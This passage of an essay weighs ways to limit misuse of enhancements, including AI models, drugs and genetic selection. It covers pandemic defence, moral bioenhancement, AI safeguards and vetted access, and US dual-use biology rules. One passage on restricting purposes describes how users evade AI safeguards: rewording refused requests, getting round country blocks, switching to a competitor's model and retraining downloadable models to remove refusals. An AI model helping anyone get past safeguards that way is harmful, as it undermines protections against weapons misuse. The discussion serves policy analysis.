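| From the first dose to the start of the main trial | 133 |
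| From the start of the main trial to authorisation | 144 |

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days to design, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The final analysis included 196 cases. The American programme that paid for this vaccine and several others cost more than $10 billion, much of it for factories that began production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

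The design took so little time because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. With a less familiar virus, design could take much longer, and AI might then save months. AI can also help choose what a vaccine should target. Shi and colleagues (2025), at MIT, tested a model called VaxSeer on ten past flu seasons. For one of the two main types of influenza A, its choices would have matched the circulating viruses better than the World Health Organization's choices did in nine of the ten seasons. For the other type, its choices would have matched at least as well in six. However, experts have to choose the strains about six months before the season because manufacturers need that long to make the doses.

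In a pandemic, doctors get results fastest from drugs that already exist. In March 2020, British researchers began testing several existing drugs in hospital patients with COVID-19, and by June had found that dexamethasone, a very cheap steroid, cut deaths among people on ventilators by about a third. Paxlovid, a newly developed pill, reached American patients in December 2021 and cost the government about $530 per course.

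AI can speed up the search for new treatments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson and colleagues, 2025), a team of AI agents designed 92 small antibody-like proteins with some human guidance. Two of them bound better to recent SARS-CoV-2 variants in the laboratory. This is promising, but a protein that binds to a virus in the laboratory may still fail in patients. The LabBench tests also showed that AI agents are still weak at choosing the next experiment.

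Skill matters most in analysing samples and designing vaccines and drugs, and AI has helped most with those tasks. AI could also save time on trial paperwork or factory planning. But it can't make trial volunteers catch a disease sooner, and people must consent before being enrolled in a trial or vaccinated. Attackers don't need consent or safety trials, so faster design alone could leave defenders further behind.

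### Why deployment matters so much

Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody did anything. Masks prevent 40% of infections, cleaner air prevents 30% of the rest, and testing and isolation prevent 30% of what remains. The average number of people that each person infects is then

3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88,

so the outbreak shrinks. Now suppose that each measure reaches too few people and prevents only half as much. The number becomes

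3 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.73,

and the outbreak grows. If it starts with 1,000 cases, there will be about 290 new cases in the tenth round of infection with full deployment, and about 246,000 with half. Scientists know exactly the same things in both examples.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. It also estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. At that point, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The obstacles included limited supply, lack of money, transport problems and, in some places, refusal.

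Software ought to be easier to deploy, because copying a patch costs almost nothing and many devices, such as new phones, install updates by themselves. Updating the computers that run a water plant is harder, because operators may not be able to switch them off. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes an NCSC warning to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. An organisation with a large security team can probably keep up, but a small council or a clinic with one part-time technician may not. The NCSC had already predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

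Many of the people left exposed had no part in the decision. Patients can't patch their hospital's computers, and poor countries could not make their own Covid-19 vaccines. In a pandemic, unprotected people can also infect those whose protection is imperfect, so rich countries have a selfish reason to care about deployment elsewhere.

### Whether resilience is enough

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They argued that an AI model often can't distinguish good uses from bad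 ones. A persuasive email, for example, might be marketing or fraud. Most protection against misuse, they concluded, has to come from elsewhere, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails.

The attacks of autumn 2026 support this view, at least for cybersecurity. Ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, whichever model the attackers used. Masks and clean air also work whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Like the cybersecurity precautions, they don't require anyone to identify malicious people, and they would save lives even if nobody ever attacked.

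Those who fear, as Bostrom does, that a single attack could be catastrophic can accept all of this and still think it isn't enough. If resilience cut the death toll of an attack by 90%, an attack that would have killed a billion people would still kill 100 million, several times as many as Covid-19 did. Societies also tend to become resilient by learning from failures. Defenders get a lot of practice against cyberattacks, which are frequent and mostly survivable, but they may get none before the first deliberate pandemic. If that pandemic were bad enough, they might never get to use what they learned from it.

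Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutional change to limit AI's effects, but it could also make misuse more dangerous, because organisations that adopt AI slowly will be slow to use it for defence. A small group of attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to approve one.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt takes the danger of a single attack very seriously but still puts much of his hope in resilience. He expects vaccines to come too late if somebody starts a pandemic in many places at once, so he wants early detection, cleaner indoor air, and enough good protective equipment to keep essential workers safe and maintain supplies of food, water and power. Because building these defences will take years, he also wants to delay the spread of the knowledge that would let thousands of people start pandemics.

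## Ways to make enhancement favour good values

Masks, patches and clean air work against any attacker, but they leave the enhancement as useful to people who want to do harm as to people who want to do good. To make it favour good values, societies could try to improve people's values along with their abilities, choose who gets the enhancement, restrict its uses, or advance only the abilities that help defenders more than attackers.

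### Compulsory moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, define moral enhancement as something that makes people try harder, for its own sake, to do what they think is right. Neither fear of prison nor learning to swim counts, even though swimming makes it easier to rescue someone from drowning. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis and so might respond to drugs, brain treatments or genetic changes. People would still have to reason about what justice requires and whose suffering counts, because no drug can provide the answers.

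In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. Suppose that 99% of the world's people volunteer for a drug that works perfectly. The other 1% is 80 million people, and all 8,000 malicious people from the earlier threshold calculation could be among them. In that case, the drug would make billions of people kinder but would not change any of the would-be mass killers. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu defended compulsion again in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

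### What the candidate drugs do

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 1,100 people that found it raises empathy by about 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.46). With an effect that size, the average person on oxytocin would score higher than about 59% of people on a placebo. Mindfulness courses of more than 24 hours had a somewhat larger effect, at 0.37 standard deviations.

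Oxytocin can make people more cooperative with their own group but also more defensive towards outsiders. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone to save a group if that person was of another race. Stronger group loyalty could make a member of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo more dangerous.

A more encouraging trial, *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, tested 180 adults. Oxytocin increased their guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made them less inclined to approve of harming people for a greater good. That might matter for somebody who believes a massacre would serve a noble cause, but the participants only judged imagined situations.

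MDMA (ecstasy) has a reputation for making people feel close to one another. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues, 2025) combined four trials with 102 people and found that the drug increased sympathy for people in photographs by 0.29 standard deviations. It did not make people better at working out what others were feeling, and across nine trials it made them worse at recognising fear in faces.

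The most surprising result is that methylphenidate, which healthy people already take to improve their concentration, reduced lying in one experiment. In *Beyond attention*, which Savulescu co-wrote, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 151 healthy adults to take methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another attention drug) or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, with £1 at stake on each roll. Honest reports would show about 50% wins. The placebo group reported 61%, which implies lying about roughly 22% of losing rolls. The methylphenidate group reported 53.7%, which implies lying about roughly 7% (Kappes and colleagues put it at 6%). Atomoxetine had no significant effect.

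If other trials confirm this, methylphenidate has a little value discrimination, because it makes people more honest as well as more alert. But it did not make them give more to charity, and cheating for small sums is very different from wanting to kill. The methylphenidate and MDMA trials tested single doses in healthy volunteers, so they provide no evidence about lasting changes or about violent people.

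Small average effects could matter if a treatment reached everybody. Suppose that altruism follows a bell curve, and that the one person in a million who wants a catastrophe is at the very bottom. Raising everyone's altruism by 0.24 standard deviations would cut the number of such people by about 70%, just as a modest gain in ability puts many more people above a high threshold. A gain of about 0.7 standard deviations would cancel the 43-fold growth in the number of people who are both able and malicious.

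This assumes that the treatment works as well on the most callous people as on volunteers, and that the effect lasts. Persson and Savulescu themselves report that therapy and reasoning do not make psychopaths care more about others. They think biomedical treatments might succeed, but say the research is "still in its infancy".

### Freedom and disputed morality

Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong. He quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that someone who has to do right shows no virtue in doing it, and says he would not want to give up freedom for survival.

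Persson and Savulescu replied that moral enhancement does not threaten freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that makes them do right more often leaves them as free as people who are already good. If a choice is free only when nothing fully determines it, no treatment could fully determine a free choice.

Harris has a better point about precision. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Peter Strawson, he says some strong aversions, such as what people feel towards someone who has tortured a person they love, are part of morality. A drug that weakened hostility in general might weaken those aversions too. He would welcome a treatment that left them intact while weakening other hostility, but doubts anyone will produce one.

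Persson and Savulescu also imagined a much more precise intervention, the "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies its limits. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that it would make everyone unfree. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time, and a machine that can change anyone's motives has the same power over everyone.

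Few people would defend a freedom to kill a billion others, and the law already denies it. Compulsory treatment is hard to justify mainly because it has to change so many people to reach the dangerous ones. If one person in a million is malicious, a government would have to treat a million people to reach each malicious one. If the treatment also killed one person in a million, it would cause about 8,000 deaths worldwide, as many as there are malicious people. Those deaths might be justified to prevent a disaster that killed billions, but only with far better evidence that the treatment works.

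Sparrow also doubts that anyone can say what would make people more moral. Sedative gas can stop an attacker, and whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing, but neither makes anyone a better person. Many Kantians think a moral person has to act on reasons they themselves accept, while consequentialists may be satisfied if people behave better. In the oxytocin trial, people became less willing to harm some for the good of many. A Kantian might well be pleased by that change, but many consequentialists would call it a mistake. A government that imposed such a drug on everybody would be taking sides in this moral disagreement.

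This disagreement would hardly matter for a treatment that removed only the wish to commit mass murder, which is wrong on almost every moral view. But the drugs that researchers have tested act on broad feelings such as empathy and guilt, and people disagree about how much of these feelings is best. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, found 85 articles that gave reasons for or against moral bioenhancement. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, still found no consensus on any relevant aspect.

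People would also have to run the programme, and Sparrow asks why we should trust them with a drug that changes everyone's motives if they are too immoral to handle the technology they already have. An authoritarian government could use the drug to make its citizens docile, which he thinks would be easier than making them good. Strong democratic institutions might prevent that, but he suspects that a society with them could deal with its problems without moral enhancement.

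*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explores whether moral bioenhancement could work without compulsion. It compares immoral behaviour to an infection, and suggests that if enough people volunteered for enhancement, such behaviour would become rarer even among those who refused, as with herd immunity. This is plausible for groups that need recruits. A cult leader would find fewer willing followers, and more people would be ready to report a plot. This effect would offer less protection against a lone attacker, like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

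### Fenton's objection

Moral enhancement by drugs or genes also has to be invented first. Fenton pointed out that this will take a great deal of scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would probably speed up. She thought it difficult, and perhaps inconsistent, to want moral enhancement sooner while wanting science to slow down. She added that if malicious people are already dangerous enough to make moral enhancement urgent, faster science becomes more appealing.

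In their reply to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu accepted that the research would take humanity deeper into danger. The best answer to her objection is the one they gave Harris, that people can have both if some of the faster research goes towards moral enhancement.

This is consistent, but whether it makes people safer depends on timing. Suppose that, at the present pace, small groups will be able to cause a catastrophe in 20 years, and moral enhancement good enough to prevent it will take 40. Doubling the speed of all research cuts these times to 10 and 20 years. The dangerous period between the two then lasts 10 years instead of 20, but begins 10 years sooner. This roughly halves the total risk if the yearly risk during that period stays the same, but increases it if faster science more than doubles the yearly risk. Directing enough of the extra research towards moral enhancement to finish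 it in 10 years would remove the dangerous period.

Nobody knows how long moral enhancement will take to develop, or whether it is possible on the scale required. Persson and Savulescu admitted that finding it could take "quite possibly too much time".

### Choosing who is enhanced

If nobody can improve everyone's values, societies could still try to give new abilities only to people whose values are good enough. Gordon and Ragonese think a good proposal should take the danger from enhanced criminals seriously, recognise the cost of delaying cognitive progress, and avoid needless delay to moral enhancement. In their view, Persson and Savulescu's proposal does only the first of these. Their own has two stages:

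1. At first, only researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement get new cognitive enhancements, under careful regulation.
2. Once a safe and effective moral enhancement exists, anyone can have it, but nobody has to. People who want cognitive enhancement must take the moral enhancement first.

This is a good answer to Fenton, because it speeds up the research she said was necessary but doesn't make everyone more capable. It also gives people a selfish reason to accept moral enhancement, since someone who doesn't care about becoming kinder may still want to become cleverer.

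One of the researchers might want to commit mass murder. Gordon and Ragonese reply that this is very unlikely in a small, carefully chosen group, and they would also use psychological screening to look for deeply dangerous people, not ordinary flaws. The arithmetic supports them. If one person in a million is malicious, a group of 10,000 researchers has about a 1% chance of including one. A test that caught 90% of malicious people and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would cut that chance to about 0.1% and exclude only about 100 harmless researchers. If a government used the same test on the whole world, it would wrongly flag about 80 million people and still miss 800 of the 8,000 malicious ones.

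Screening can fail badly, as it did with Bruce Ivins, and it seems very hard to measure how well a test detects something so rare. Gordon and Ragonese concede that an enhancement could also leak from the researchers to the public, but they consider this risk smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

They also respond to the complaint that the enhanced might gain power over everyone else. They argue that enhancing only a few researchers would limit this risk, and that letting everyone volunteer later would spread the benefits. Under their plan, though, scientists working on cancer or vaccines would not be enhanced until moral enhancement exists, which could take decades.

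The public stage depends on how reliably moral enhancement works on malicious people. Suppose that cognitive enhancement makes a malicious person 43 times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, as in the threshold calculation. Malicious people who refuse the moral enhancement get no new abilities, so they are no more dangerous than before. Among those who accept it, the danger falls only if the moral enhancement fails on fewer than 1 in 43, or about 2.3%. If it cured 90% of them, the group as a whole would still become more than four times as dangerous.

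Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that anything like this would probably fail politically. Someone who invents a way to raise intelligence has a strong moral reason to share it, though they don't have to share it with everyone immediately. Keeping it for a chosen few would also cause a lot of justified conflict, even if the choice were morally right. Largely because of that conflict, Benson-Tilsen thinks selecting users to any great extent would be impractical in many situations.

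The argument is strongest for genetic selection. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so the public has a legitimate interest in equal access to it. Officials also can't examine the values of a child who doesn't exist yet, only those of the parents, which the child may not share. The problem with drugs is that people pass them on, as shown by the millions of Americans who take stimulants without a medical reason.

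The argument is weaker for AI models that stay on a company's computers. Companies already choose who can use some of these models, and most of the public has tolerated this, perhaps because the versions open to everyone are nearly as useful for most work.

### Restricting purposes

An AI company can judge a user's requests instead of the user's character. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often run separate programs called classifiers, which check requests and answers for signs of danger. They also monitor accounts over time, because someone can split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. When they find a problem, they can close the account or take a milder step. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

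Any such rule blocks some people who mean no harm, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be killer may ask the same question about the same virus. The misuse–use trade-off is that a company can block more misuse only by also blocking more legitimate use, unless it gets better at telling the two apart.

Suppose that an AI company receives 10 million requests about biology, and 100 of them come from people who want to cause a catastrophe. The company can choose between two settings:

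| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 | 5 | about 100,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | about 500,000 |

Moving to the strict setting stops 4 more dangerous requests and blocks about 400,000 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if one dangerous answer might lead to a pandemic, but not if the answers are easy to find elsewhere. Some of the blocked requests would come from people working on vaccines and detection, so blocking them weakens defence. A better classifier could stop more dangerous requests while blocking fewer legitimate ones.

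Another way to ease the trade-off is vetted access, in which a company loosens its rules for users it has checked. In November 2026, Anthropic released two equally capable versions of the same underlying model, with different permitted uses. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

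Suppose the company never blocks requests from vetted organisations, which send half of the legitimate requests, and applies the strict setting to everyone else. It then blocks about 250,000 legitimate requests instead of 500,000. If 2 of the 100 dangerous requests also come from inside those organisations, the company answers 3 dangerous requests instead of 1. Vetting therefore brings back the problem of dangerous insiders, which laboratories also have with their staff.

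People can also lie about who they are or what they want. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases got round its country blocks, and in one case the requests that Claude refused went to another company's model. One company's refusals therefore achieve little if a competitor has an equally capable model and looser rules. Users can also reword a refused request and try again, as participants in the RAND trial did.

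Downloadable models are a harder problem. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't see what they ask, close their account or take the model back. Built-in refusals offer some protection at first, but users can retrain the model to remove them. The developer's last real chance to prevent misuse is before release, when it decides what to teach the model and whether to publish it.

Restrictions on the best models can still give defenders time, because downloadable models usually take some months to catch up. If that takes eight months, most attackers will lack the new abilities for that long. That is enough time to install a software patch many times over, but it is much too short to stockpile billions of masks.

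### Choosing which abilities to advance

Companies and governments can also influence which abilities arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Changing the order can be enough, without permanently banning any technology. If a method of attack will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, people are exposed for 5 years. Developing the defence 5 years sooner removes that gap without delaying the attack.

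The approach works best for narrow abilities. A model that recognises human pathogens in sewage helps people find outbreaks and is of very little use to attackers. Promoting cleaner air is even safer. Most of the flaws that AI has found in open-source software still have no confirmed patch, so a better tool for writing and testing patches would help defenders more than one that found more flaws.

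This approach is much harder to apply to something as general as reasoning. A vaccine designer has to understand how the virus works, so nobody can teach a person to reason well about vaccines but badly about viruses. The same is true of planning and persuasion, so the abilities that make an enhancement broad are also the hardest to direct towards defence. Better air filters raise f, the factor by which defences improve, without changing s, the attackers' success rate. Better reasoning raises both, and which rises more depends on the bottlenecks on each side.

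AI developers can partly get round this by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model reasons well but contains little information about weapons. But a model that can search the internet may find some of what was left out, and one that reasons very well may work out some of the rest. Leaving out too much would also make the model less useful to doctors. Drugs and embryo selection don't offer even this much control. A genetic score for IQ, for example, can't pick out children who will be good specifically at vaccine design.

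Narrow tools can also have unexpected uses. A system for designing venom toxins, like the one in Anthropic's cases, could help make weapons as well as medicines. Someone deciding which abilities to advance has to foresee such uses years ahead, with less information than a company has when it reads an actual request.

### What each route needs to know

The four routes need very different amounts of information about the user:

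| Route | What someone has to know about the user | How it most easily fails |
|---|---|---|
| Improving everyone's values | Nothing beforehand, but afterwards whether the treatment worked | It doesn't work on the most callous people, or a government uses it to make people obedient |
| Choosing who is enhanced | What the person intends, now and for as long as they keep the ability | A dangerous person passes the checks, or the enhancement leaks |
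| Restricting purposes | What the person is doing with it, request by request | The user disguises the purpose or finds a copy with no restrictions |
| Choosing abilities | Nothing | The ability turns out to help attackers as well |

Intentions are the hardest of these to find out, especially for someone who has never done anything wrong. They can also change, so a student who passes every check at 20 may join a violent group at 30 and still have the enhancement. Restricting what the enhancement can be used for avoids much of this difficulty, because a company can respond when a user's requests change. But this works only while the company controls the tool, which is possible with some AI models but not with changes to the body.

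Combining vetting with restrictions on what an enhancement may be used for does not stop attackers who have downloaded a copy. Suppose that each measure alone would stop 90% of attackers and that the two fail independently, so only 1% of attackers would get past both. If 5% of attackers have a downloaded copy, about 6% get through, and making both measures perfect would reduce this only to 5%. An enhancement that never gave attackers much help would be just as safe after a leak, but nobody knows how to build one for general reasoning.

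## What the governance of dual-use biology has taught

Biologists and governments have been trying for fifty years to get the benefits of dangerous research without the disasters. They have used voluntary pauses, a treaty, reviews of papers and grants, checks on staff and limits on materials. Each of these measures tests an idea that someone might apply to human enhancement, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

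### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them feared that microbes carrying this DNA might cause disease, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous, and that a few should wait.

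Precautions depended on the type of experiment, and the people who decided on them were largely the scientists who wanted to do the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Anyone who took its money had to follow them, and many companies chose to. The feared diseases never appeared, and NIH gradually relaxed the rules. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk work.

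Asilomar worked under unusually good conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of their leaders knew one another, and nearly all depended on public grants. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting is therefore evidence that scientists can agree on how to avoid accidents, but it provides hardly any evidence about people who want to cause harm.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a vaccine company may grow anthrax bacteria but an army may not grow the same bacteria to put in bombs. Because the treaty doesn't rely on a list of agents, it also covers ones that nobody had thought of in 1975.

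The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so each state judges its own compliance. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that kept the treaty's official texts, yet it broke the treaty on a huge scale, largely through an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

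Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Almost every country has now joined the treaty, and it may well have discouraged other states from starting programmes, but it did not stop a programme with tens of thousands of staff.

### Seven experiments of concern

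After the anthrax letters of 2001, American officials worried that published research might help terrorists. A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
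- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such experiments first, and journals to take responsibility for what they published. It also proposed a national board of experts, which the government created in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could advise but had no power to stop an experiment or block a paper.

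### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011, when a Dutch group and an American one submitted papers on the altered H5N1 viruses to *Science* and *Nature*. NIH had helped fund both groups. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary pause that lasted about a year instead of the 60 days they had expected.

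In February, a World Health Organization meeting made up mostly of flu experts backed full publication. The board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously on the American paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the Dutch one. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The researchers had explained that the viruses were less deadly to the laboratory animals than many people had assumed, and supporters said the findings would help officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Also, nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to scientists who needed them.

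The board's first recommendation would have come late even if it had stood. The viruses already existed, one of the scientists had described the results at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read the papers. Unlike the board, the Dutch government had the legal power to treat the paper as an export that needed a licence. The lead Dutch scientist, Ron Fouchier, applied for one under protest and got it.

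### American funding rules since 2012

After the bird flu dispute, the United States moved the decision from publication to funding. It has changed the rules several times since.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy, extended to universities in 2014 | One of 15 listed agents, combined with one of seven effects | Funding agencies, later with university committees | Work on unlisted agents needed no review |
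| 2014 funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | White House and funding agencies | 21 projects stopped, of which 10 later got exceptions |
| 2017 review framework | Work expected to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Funding agencies refer projects to a health department panel | The panel reviewed only three projects in about five years |
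| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, or work that might make any pathogen a pandemic threat | Researchers and universities, then funding agencies | An executive order called for its replacement the day before it took effect |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work might have one of seven outcomes and do serious harm to society | Researchers and universities, then one independent body | Not yet fully in operation |

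Accidents in government laboratories led to the 2014 pause. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. The pause ended in December 2017, when the review framework replaced it. Few projects went through that review. They included new work by the two groups behind the bird flu papers, and the government agreed to fund it.

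The 2024 policy was meant to merge the separate rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pathogens. It sorted research into two categories and barred federal money for either in seven countries, including China and Russia (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new species, often to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines.

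### Where the replacement stands in December 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Under the 2012 policy, nearly the same seven outcomes led to a review if the work involved one of 15 agents, whereas the new ban applies whatever the agent.

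If a project might have such an outcome, but the chance is too low for the project to be banned, a new independent body must review it. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is in this group. Their university's review committee, with at least five experts, weighs the risks and benefits and writes a safety plan. The independent body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency, and it may audit up to a quarter of the statements that work isn't covered. After a false statement, a researcher or university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

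The new policy has formally replaced all the earlier ones but is not yet fully in operation. It gives agencies two different deadlines for their detailed guidance, 17 November 2026 in one place and 16 January 2027 in another. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance is out and the independent body is running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps paused projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. NIH does not seem to have published those requirements by early December. Universities have until 16 January to set up their committees.

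### What the reviews stopped, and at what cost

Few projects have been affected. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 50,000 grants NIH funds. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involved antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. If the aim was to prevent pandemics, many of these projects were poor targets.

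Counting stopped projects also misses the studies that researchers never propose because they expect trouble. The Johns Hopkins immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the new policy may be intended to deter such proposals, saying in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that it was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safer laboratories and better training instead of banning work that might help detect or treat disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

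Some supporters of strict rules dislike the policy too. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter controls for more than a decade, told Reardon that it might turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". This is because the policy bans funding if there is a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review if the likelihood is "non-trivial", but gives no number for either. Two reasonable committees could disagree about whether the same proposal needs a review or can't be funded at all.

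Numerical risk estimates might not help much. In 2014, Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on flu viruses able to spread between mammals had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic by accident, with an expected death toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million people a year. Fouchier, using different assumptions about safety measures, put the chance at about 1 in 33 billion per year. Even their lower figure is over three million times as high as his. If experts can differ by this much about one kind of experiment in a known type of laboratory, a committee would find it far harder to estimate the risk from making millions of people more intelligent.

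Nobody knows how much the rules have improved safety. Under the 2017 framework, agencies referred only three projects to the review panel in about five years, which could mean that very little research of this kind existed or that agencies failed to refer it. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the framework's test, whether researchers could "reasonably" expect to create a dangerous pathogen, was too vague to apply consistently. The dispute has also been mainly about accidents. None of these reviews is known to have stopped a scientist who wanted to start a pandemic, although such a scientist would be unlikely to disclose that aim in a grant application.

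### Research that public money doesn't pay for

Rules attached to government grants don't cover research funded in other ways. In 2018, Canadian scientists published their reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. An American company had paid for the work, and American funding rules did not apply. In 2022, Boston University drew criticism for an experiment that combined parts of two coronavirus strains. Its own committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. NIH said the researchers should have told it beforehand, but the university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to inform NIH.

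The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Any institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all its research, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded work of the dangerous kinds each year. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy, covering them fully would require a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will monitor biological research that uses AI instead of refusing to fund it.

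### Checking the people

Other controls apply to people. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by post after claiming to run a laboratory. Congress responded with rules on who could send and receive the most dangerous agents, and after the anthrax letters it added checks on everyone who handles them.

Seeking access to an agent or toxin on a federal list triggers a background check. The FBI searches its databases for red flags such as serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and links to terrorism, and the CDC or the agriculture department then grants or refuses access. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. These extra duties were introduced after the FBI concluded that the anthrax attacker was an approved scientist at an army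 laboratory.

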